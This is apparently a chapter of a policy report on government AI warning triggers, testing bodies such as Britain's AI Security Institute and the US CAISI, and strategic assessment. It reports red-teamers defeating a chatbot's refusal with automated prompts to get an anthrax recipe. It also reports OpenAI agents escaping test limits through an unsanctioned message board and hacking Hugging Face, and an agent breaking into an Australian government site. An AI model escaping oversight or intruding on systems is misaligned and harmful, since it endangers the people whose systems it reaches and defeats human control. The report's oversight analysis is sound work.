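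If the government waited for a second trigger, equally accurate and independent of the first, four alarms in five would be real, but it would miss 19 per cent of the jumps instead of 10. In practice, the two triggers would also tend to be wrong together, since most AI indicators respond to the same few models. It therefore makes sense to let one trigger start something cheap, such as a two-week review, and to require more evidence before anything expensive or hard to reverse. A few unnecessary reviews would do little harm, but two or three unnecessary shutdowns of data centres would probably end public support for the whole system.

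### Disputes over whether a line was crossed

Anthropic's own thresholds show how hard it can be to agree that a trigger has been met. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports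 that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

Better measurement would not have settled this argument. METR's best estimate of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 is 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who goes by the central estimate will say a threshold of 2 has not been crossed, but someone who wants to be reasonably sure of staying below 2 will say it has. A government can avoid some of this disagreement by deciding beforehand which number counts, and by having someone other than the company concerned decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

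Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would start a response automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. They conclude that indicators are better for structuring a continuing assessment than for committing a government to particular responses. The same history could equally support committing to responses in advance, because governments that had promised nothing were free to ignore each milestone. A reasonable compromise is for a trigger to start a review automatically and for ministers to decide the response, with a duty to publish their reasons if they change nothing.

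### Indicators that wear out or come too late

A trigger can also fail because AI systems become too capable for the test it relies on. RAND's list of indicators puts the best systems well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but an earlier chapter of the same review reports a score of about 85 per cent for one of them. METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in January, but by May the best system had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure.

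Replacing an outdated test can also set off a trigger when the model has not changed. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes on METR's old set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the January set, so the switch would have set off a 3-hour trigger. Testers can run both sets on the same models, as METR did for 14 of them, and officials can then reset the trigger before the old test stops working.

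Some warning signs, such as a measured acceleration of research, appear only once the process they warn of is under way. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025 and published its findings 13 months later. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The evidence against this came from models that Anthropic had trained between July and October but not released.

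Governments can partly make up for this by treating missing evidence as a trigger too. If a developer's figure for AI's share of its research was more than three months old, a review would start automatically and the developer would have to supply an updated figure. Under that rule, the age of Anthropic's August figure would have triggered a review by the end of November.

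## Government bodies that test AI systems

Officials can make a developer send newer figures, but they still need someone who can tell whether the figures are right. Technical assessment does this by testing what AI systems can do and how well their safeguards hold. In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute ask a chatbot what they would need to make an anthrax weapon. It refused, so they used their own software to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. After such tests, the researchers tell the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of the reporter's article.

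### What the work requires

A testing body needs researchers who could work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Testers who are less skilled than a determined attacker will pass systems that the attacker can break. The British institute pays up to £145,000 a year for all but its most senior posts, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that a state has to keep replacing them.

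Government testing bodies need computing power to repeat their tests, because AI systems do not give the same result every time. The institute normally repeats each task ten times per model, so a set of 200 tasks requires 2,000 runs for every new release. Testing bodies also need secure premises, because they handle dangerous instructions, and sometimes models with the safeguards removed, that could cause serious harm if they leaked.

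Access to unreleased models gives governments time to prepare and companies time to fix problems. It can also reveal more than access to the finished product. If a released chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers may not know whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards blocked the request. Developers therefore often give US government testers versions with reduced or no safeguards, Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

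Finally, testers need the freedom to publish enough for outsiders to judge their work and to prevent companies from hiding bad results. This freedom has limits, because a full account of a successful attack would help other attackers. The British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

### How Britain built its institute

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's mission as preventing surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control over AI.

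The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The emphasis moved towards security, but loss of control remained a concern for Peter Kyle, the minister responsible. He wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The examples of current research that the institute has since given do not include bias.

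The AI Security Institute began inside the science and technology ministry. In the summer of 2026 the government scrapped that ministry and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. This makes it easier for its staff to reach the prime minister, as their letter of November 2026 showed, but it also lets ministers rename, move or redirect the institute without passing a law. eWeek reported that an earlier plan for an AI bill would have made it an "arm's length" body, with more independence from ministers.

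It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the present rate of spending, that would pay for nearly two more years.

### What the institute tests and publishes

The institute tests AI systems' cyber skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology, and ability to work alone. It also assesses safeguards, effects on society, and signs that a system could escape human control. The simplest tests are questions that a computer can mark. In harder tests, an AI system writes a laboratory protocol or attacks a simulated computer network. Experts also try to break safeguards by hand, and some studies compare volunteers who have access to AI with volunteers who do not.

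In one study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The implications for safety depend on how many people would have succeeded without AI. If 20 per cent of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would raise the success rate to 54 per cent. If only 1 per cent succeeded, AI would raise the rate to about 4.5 per cent. The institute confirmed some protocols in a real laboratory, but this study tested whether volunteers could write a protocol, not whether they could use it to recover a virus.

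The institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. But for certain kinds of harmful request, one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort to break as those of another model released six months earlier. A minister who heard only one of these findings might think that safeguards were useless or that the problem was nearly solved.

Both findings come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the AI Security Institute brought together two years of tests. The report says that its results are not a forecast and do not compare particular models or developers. It also withholds details of the most dangerous tasks. Its stated aims are to show how AI and its safeguards are changing and to promote a shared understanding, not to recommend policies. This restraint probably helps the institute stay on good terms with companies and ministers, but a hospital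 choosing between two AI suppliers cannot learn from the report which has the weaker safeguards.

### The American counterpart

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). Its official NIST page now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its third name in three years.

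The centre's latest change of name appears to be mostly a change of vocabulary. In 2025 its role was to help industry test "commercial AI systems", and now the wording is "commercial SI systems". Both terms refer to the same kinds of product, so "super intelligence" does not have its usual meaning here. The change from "safety" to "standards and innovation" a year earlier was a better indication of the centre's priorities.

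| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, before the new money | About $10 million |
| Basis for testing | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements |
| Main subjects | Cyber, chemistry and biology, loss of control, safeguards, influence on people | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical weapons; foreign AI systems |
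| Other duties | Paying for outside research; coordinating an international network | Acting as industry's main contact in government; standards; opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome |

The American figure of $10 million comes from press reports, since NIST's page gives no budget. The Associated Press put it at about one-eighth of the British figure. Britain's official £66 million was worth about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May, so if the $10 million is correct, the fraction is nearer one-ninth and the AP's comparison is about right.

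The smaller body had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It can also test models in classified facilities and call on specialists from other agencies. Its position is awkward in a different way, because it has to look for dangers in American products while helping American companies resist regulation abroad.

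### Six weeks in autumn 2026

In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos before or soon after its announcement. It published its findings within six days, giving the government evidence that did not depend on the company's own claims. Ministers then warned business leaders in an open letter, citing the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before.

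In June the United States temporarily blocked foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 1 September the company launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners and, for the first time, left the British institute out of testing before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had requested this. If Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times article, is accurate, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the best models would mean.

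The suspicion was at least partly right. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request concerned the order of testing, so the newspapers that called it a "ban" overstated it. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

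On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. Reuters asked the White House and both companies for comment but got no immediate reply (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access. When a reporter asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit).

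A gap of six weeks does limited damage. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about a quarter in six weeks. Permanent exclusion would do much more damage. Britain could still test open models, which anyone can download, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts these four to eight months behind the best closed ones. At the same rate of doubling, the best system Britain could be sure of testing would complete tasks only a quarter to a half as long as the leading system could.

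### What voluntary access is worth

Companies have reasons to cooperate voluntarily. They get free testing by people who are good at breaking AI systems, and they can tell customers that a government body has examined the product. Britain got early access to Mythos and Astra without any legal power to require it.

But a company that chooses which models to submit also influences what the government believes. Suppose five new models can complete 40, 45, 50, 55 and 80 per cent of a set of cyber tasks. If the developer of the best one withholds it, officials will think the most capable model can complete only 55 per cent. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it could still test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable answer when the leading companies' models are similarly capable, because officials can then learn a lot about the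 others by testing one strong model. It is weaker when a company withholds the model it considers its best at cyber work and biology, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

Voluntary access can also make testers cautious. The institute had published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 shortly before it was left out. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing it, and the American request is a much better explanation. But any tester that depends on a company's goodwill has to wonder whether publishing an embarrassing result will mean losing access to the next model.

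### What legal powers would change

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute was still testing by consent in autumn 2026.

A law could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, set a minimum time for tests, and protect the testers' right to publish. It could also require developers to share information about how they train their models. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive this information, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies explain their methods in general terms but withhold the details. A legal duty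 would make what the testers learn depend less on each company's willingness to cooperate.

Such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was supplying that model only to American organisations. It also could not have overridden an American order. Suppose an American developer earns 4 per cent of its revenue in Britain, and the British government demands a model that the American government forbids it to share. The developer would lose that 4 per cent by leaving the British market, but it could lose far more by defying its own government. British powers would therefore help when a company is reluctant to share a model, but not when the United States forbids it to. The American government is in a stronger position because most of the leading developers are under its jurisdiction, though its own testers also work by voluntary agreement.

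Compulsion could also make cooperation worse. Engineers who now discuss problems freely with the institute might hand over only what the law listed, after their lawyers had checked it. But OpenAI and Anthropic both told a parliamentary committee in October that governments must set rules, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. It is easier to support rules in general than a specific duty to hand over an unreleased model, so Parliament could usefully ask both companies about that duty.

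### Options for states without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer and less bargaining power than Britain, but they face many of the same dangers. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website. The site held health statistics, and the government is not aware of the agent accessing any personal medical records.

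A government could set up a small team. Ten researchers on the British institute's top ordinary salary would cost £1.45 million a year in pay, about 2 per cent of that institute's budget. They could not test every new model in depth, but they could read other people's results critically, try released models in the country's own languages and attack copies of the country's public systems. Australia's AI Safety Institute, a body of this kind, was still being set up in May 2026, when the government signed an agreement with Britain to share information and do joint research (Australian Government (2026)). In 2023 Singapore agreed to develop tests with the British institute through an existing agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and has since formed its own institute. Starting inside an existing agency is probably cheaper, though an agency with other duties may give testing less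 attention.

States can also share the work of testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include Kenya, Canada, Singapore, the European Union and the United States. Britain has coordinated it since December 2025, according to a minister's speech in Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The network works on the science of testing, so members can learn how to run good tests, but membership does not by itself give them access to unreleased models or the right to see other members' secret results.

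A third option is to rely on an ally. This costs almost nothing, but the events of September showed how fragile it can be. Suppose a small state gets its warnings from the British government. Each warning then depends on the developer sharing the model, the US government allowing this, and the British government passing on the findings. If each has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, and the decisions are independent, the warning arrives 73 per cent of the time. In practice the decisions are linked, and a dispute with the US government could stop every warning at once.

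The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is available to everyone. Kyle cited the 2025 edition in his letter to Parliament, so even a government with its own testers found it useful. It suits a state that needs a broad account of the risks from a source other than a developer or a single foreign government. A state cannot use it to learn about a model that a company finished last week, or to find out whether that model could break into the state's tax system.

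In a small state, the people who test local systems can also use the international report and take part in the network, but they would still lack early access to new models.

### Independence and closeness

The experience that makes a testing body's staff competent also ties them to the companies they test. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its research leaders have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who have built such systems know where to look for faults, but they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers matter, or hope to work with them again.

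Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The sale removed a conflict of interest but cost him a great deal of money. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was expected to reach $900 billion. A government that expects everyone to sell such stakes will lose some good candidates, but it would be hard to trust a verdict on Anthropic from someone who might gain or lose a fortune by it.

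Rules for people who move from government to AI developers are less settled. In September 2026 Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, after a controversy over his new job at Anthropic. The government had reportedly been willing to let him do both, and the company said he would stay out of any ARIA business that concerned it. MPs asked in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) what checks officials had made and whether ministers would review the rules on such moves. ARIA does not test models for the government, but the same questions apply to the institute's staff. Banning them from joining a developer for a year or two would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make a "tour of duty" much less attractive to the people the institute most needs.

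Government bodies can also come to depend on AI companies for money and equipment. Britain's new biosecurity programme is to receive £165 million from the state and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. Its scientists might then have to report on a danger created by a company whose help they could not easily replace. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

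If testers were completely insulated from companies, they could test only released products, not the systems companies use in-house. The institute's record also gives some reason for confidence, since it has reported weaknesses in every system it has tested. But because the *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not compare developers, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute treats them all alike. The institute could address this by giving Parliament's committees the results for each company in confidence, though it would first have to be easier to reach. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that the institute had left a July request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away.

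## Government bodies that judge what the findings mean

Strategic assessment means judging what technical findings and other evidence mean for a state's security, economy and policy. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025, but nobody could derive a policy from that finding alone.

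The sensible response to a test result can depend on things AI testers do not study, such as rivals' plans, foreign hackers and the speed of repairs. Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can break into a copy of a water company's control network in three attempts out of ten, which no earlier model could do. Forty real networks share the weakness, and engineers can repair four a week. If the developer agrees to wait ten weeks before releasing the model, the engineers can repair them all. But if a rival developer plans to release an equally capable model in four weeks, they can repair only 16 by then, and the government might have to cut the other 24 off from the internet. If a hostile state can already break into such networks without AI, the repairs were urgent before the test.

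### A steering committee in the Pentagon

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The Act also gives seats to the holders of eleven other posts, including the second-in-command of each armed service, the department's chief AI officer, and its heads of research, purchasing, intelligence and finance. The secretary can add others from the department and from innovation centres that work with it.

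The committee has six duties:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI that is more advanced than any existing system, including systems that approach or reach AGI.
- Forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from today's leading models to computer chips modelled on the brain.
- Assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI.
- Study what happens to commanders' work when the department builds advanced AI into its networks.
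- Draw up a strategy for adopting AI that covers safeguards, ways for people to override it, costs and measurable goals.
- Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and develop defences.

The committee must meet at least once every three months, so it should have met at least twice by the start of October if the secretary kept to the deadline. The deputy secretary has to report the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish everything except a classified annex. The Act defines AI but not AGI, so the committee has to choose between the capability and economic definitions.

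A defence-only committee has the advantage that its members can see secret intelligence, direct large budgets and start work without first negotiating with other departments. Several of the national security problems that Mitre described, such as wonder weapons and changes in what makes a country strong, also fall within its remit.

The committee will miss much outside defence, because none of its duties mentions jobs, tax receipts, competition between companies or the concentration of power at home. The Act covers people's ability to override AI only in the department's own systems. If a company's AI agents escaped and spread through hospital computers, health and homeland security officials would have to respond, but they will have no seat on the committee that studies this danger.

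The members also have a stake in the answers. Much of their work is to help the department adopt AI, so a general who wants a fleet of autonomous drones may end up judging whether such a fleet is safe. A department whose budget grows with foreign threats has some incentive to overstate a rival's progress, and with AGI, a mistaken belief about a rival can itself cause a crisis.

### The Super Intelligence Force

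President Trump announced a somewhat broader body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. It reports directly to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Trump also named as members Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the defence department's head of research. Michael's post also gives him a seat on the Pentagon committee.

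The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the force will also examine how people report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

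"Super Intelligence" here means advanced AI in general, as it does in the American testing centre's new name. On 29 September Trump had told federal agencies to use the term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", in an order that also called for a proposed federal definition. Depending on how officials define the term, the report could concentrate on systems that far exceed the best humans or on the chatbots people use today.

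The force's purpose is clearer. Trump wants it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to his post quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. In Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton says that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help America deal with the other risks. He may be right, but a strategic assessment should test this claim, and the force starts by assuming it. If the evidence suggested that racing was more dangerous than coming second, the force's members would have to tell the president that the aim he gave them was a mistake.

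### The letter of 29 November

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, received a strategic judgement directly from the body that tests AI models. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, wrote to him on Sunday 29 November 2026. On Monday he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, and the government published the full letter that afternoon at his request.

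Inc. Russia gives the main steps of the letter's argument:

1. AI does a growing share of AI research. Each OpenAI researcher now manages, on an average day, agent work equal to nearly six eight-hour days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
2. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems.
3. Mistakes that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models.

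The letter adds that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also lists reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The OpenAI figure deserves some caution because it measures how much work the agents do, and some of that work may be useless.

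Their conclusion, which begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", is that on the current course AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, and that the harm could be significant. Burnham read this sentence to the MPs with its caveats, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. But in the Prime Minister's Office's press release, he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without mentioning high uncertainty.

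Analysts' caveats have failed to reach the public before, with worse results. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, and the Butler review later found that the dossier had not made clear enough how limited the intelligence was. In 2026 anyone could compare Burnham's words with the letter within hours, which is a good argument for publishing the analysis rather than a minister's summary.

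### Likelihood and confidence

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. To prevent such ambiguity, intelligence agencies now attach numbers to a fixed set of words. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British ones use a "probability yardstick", shown here in its commonly printed form.

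| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

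The scales suit predictions about troop movements better than predictions about rare disasters. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about an 8 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2031. That is "very unlikely" on the US scale and falls into a gap between two terms on the UK scale. A minister who hears "very unlikely" may stop listening, even though a difference of 8 percentage points justified spending £1.5 billion in the earlier benefits example.

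Likelihood also differs from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying if the chance of an accident is above 30 per cent, and two teams of analysts put the chance at 20 per cent. The first team has excellent evidence, and more tests would hardly change its figure, so ministers can turn the safeguard down. The second team has very little evidence. It sees a one-in-five chance that a month of tests would raise its figure to 60 per cent, and expects the figure to fall to 10 per cent otherwise. The average is still 20 per cent, but ministers would be wise to pay for the tests before they decide. A report that gave only the likelihood would not show this difference.

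Directive 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The British letter comes close to combining them when it uses "highly uncertain" and "could" in one sentence. The Institute is not an intelligence agency and presumably does not have to follow such rules, but the sentence shows why they exist. "Could" is not on either scale. One reader might take it to mean 5 per cent and another 50, and neither could tell whether the uncertainty was about the pace of research, the safety techniques or the harm.

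The judgement might instead have read like this invented example: "If companies keep automating research at this year's rate, some of them are likely to rely on code in 2027 that no person has checked. We have low confidence in this judgement, because most of our figures come from the companies." A minister would learn from this that better access to company data could quickly improve the advice. People could also check the prediction a year later. They can't check the original wording, because it remains true whether or not anything goes wrong, so the Institute can't build up a record of accuracy or learn from its mistakes.

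### When no single term fits

The case for vague wording is that under deep uncertainty a precise term may overstate what the analysts know. Suppose the experts a government trusts put the chance of losing control of an AI system by 2030 at between 5 and 60 per cent. That range covers five of the seven terms on either scale. An analyst who chose "unlikely" as a compromise would hide the disagreement, and the minister might plan as if all the experts thought the chance was about 30 per cent.

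Analysts can instead report the whole range, as with the imprecise probabilities discussed earlier, and say what the experts disagree about and which decisions depend on who is right. A term from the scale may still suit some parts of the judgement. For example, it is much easier to estimate whether companies will automate more of their research next year than whether today's safety techniques will work on models that nobody has built.

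Low confidence is not always a reason to wait for better evidence. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports on a letter warning that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. If so, leaders who act only on high-confidence warnings may not get one from analysts until it is too late to prepare. The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of danger, which would justify almost any measure against almost any threat. Ministers can ask how the evidence would differ if the worry were unfounded. If it would look the same, the warning rests more on argument than on observation, and they should judge the argument.

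### Five tests of a strategic body

On the day he read out the letter, Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, naming himself as chair but no other members. Its task is to seize the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who make decisions, so it needs someone else to write the analysis. The table compares the current British design, made up of the Institute and the committee, with the two American bodies.

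| | AI Futures Steering Committee | Super Intelligence Force | AI Security Institute and AI Cabinet Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secret evidence | Military intelligence, but no power in the Act to demand data from companies | Its head oversees all the US intelligence agencies | Unreleased models, if companies agree; ministers can also see intelligence |
| Breadth across ministries | Defence only | Intelligence, defence, competition and government staff | Potentially all of them |
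| Protection from political pressure | Weak: its members have budgets and programmes at stake | Weak: it answers to the president, who chose its aim | Weak: ministers can redirect the Institute |
| Continuity after elections | Ends on 31 December 2027, before the next presidential election | Any president can abolish it | Any prime minister can abolish either, but the Institute has outlived a change of ruling party |
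| Duty to answer the analysis | Congress and the public get a report, but nobody has to reply | None announced | None in law, though Burnham responded within a day |

No body in the table has all the secret evidence that a full assessment requires. Different officials hold companies' unpublished data, the government's list of its weaknesses, and intelligence about rival states. The Institute has personal links to the intelligence world, since a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has served as its interim director. Britain could also give the task to its Joint Intelligence Committee, which has combined secret and public evidence for ministers since 1936. The committee knows more about foreign armies than about AI or jobs, so it would need help from the Institute and the Treasury.

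All three designs are weak against political pressure, and the American testing centre shows how much this can matter. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre seems to have run tests a few days before the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. The centre kept its skilled staff and carried on testing throughout, but nobody had a duty to consider its findings.

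British analysts are much closer to their leaders, which creates a different problem. In August 2025 Jade Leung, the Institute's technology chief, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). This gave the Institute's testers excellent access to Downing Street. But part of the adviser's job was to help Britain benefit from AI, and someone who has recommended a policy may find it hard to report later that the evidence is against it. Intelligence agencies traditionally keep analysts out of policymaking for this reason, though as a result their reports sometimes miss what ministers need to know.

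The next test, continuity, depends on more than the law. Congress created the Pentagon committee by statute, but the committee will expire about eleven months after its report is due. The British institute has no statute but has survived under governments of both main parties. A legal basis helps most when a new leader is hostile or uninterested. Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had, but a prime minister who was not persuaded could have ignored the same letter.

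A legal duty to respond would protect against this. Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress, and the government must reply. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but they must respond publicly, and the system has outlasted several prime ministers. A similar law for AI could give ministers 60 days to say what they accept, what they reject and why. Six months would be too slow, since the length of tasks that AI can complete may double in less than four months.

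Such a duty has drawbacks. Analysts who know that their work will be published may soften it to spare ministers embarrassment, and much of the evidence is secret. Section 1535 offers a partial solution. In it, the US Congress requires a public report but allows a classified annex. A government could also respond to every assessment without committing to anything, and only persistent questions from outside would reveal the evasion.

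### What legislators can ask

A parliamentary committee can ask those questions. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, sent the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made of the incident's implications for Britain's AI safety framework. She also asked whether anyone has to report such incidents, what the government had discussed with developers, and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

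Testing more models would not have answered Onwurah's letter. A technical account of the incident would explain how the agents communicated and which weaknesses they used. A strategic account would cover whether British departments depend on Hugging Face, how soon the British government would hear about a similar escape from an American laboratory, and whether British law would let ministers respond. If no official had worked this out, the letter gave the government a reason to start. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it, so experts outside government would be able to criticise any answer.

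Her committee was asking about an event that newspapers had already covered. MPs cannot easily ask about an assessment they have never heard of, and they learned about the November letter only because Burnham chose to read it to them. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, can see secret material, but it deals mainly with the intelligence agencies. Responsibility for AI is also scattered. Narayan works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. When Byrne complained about the long wait for a meeting with the Institute, his committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, which the Institute's tests hardly cover.

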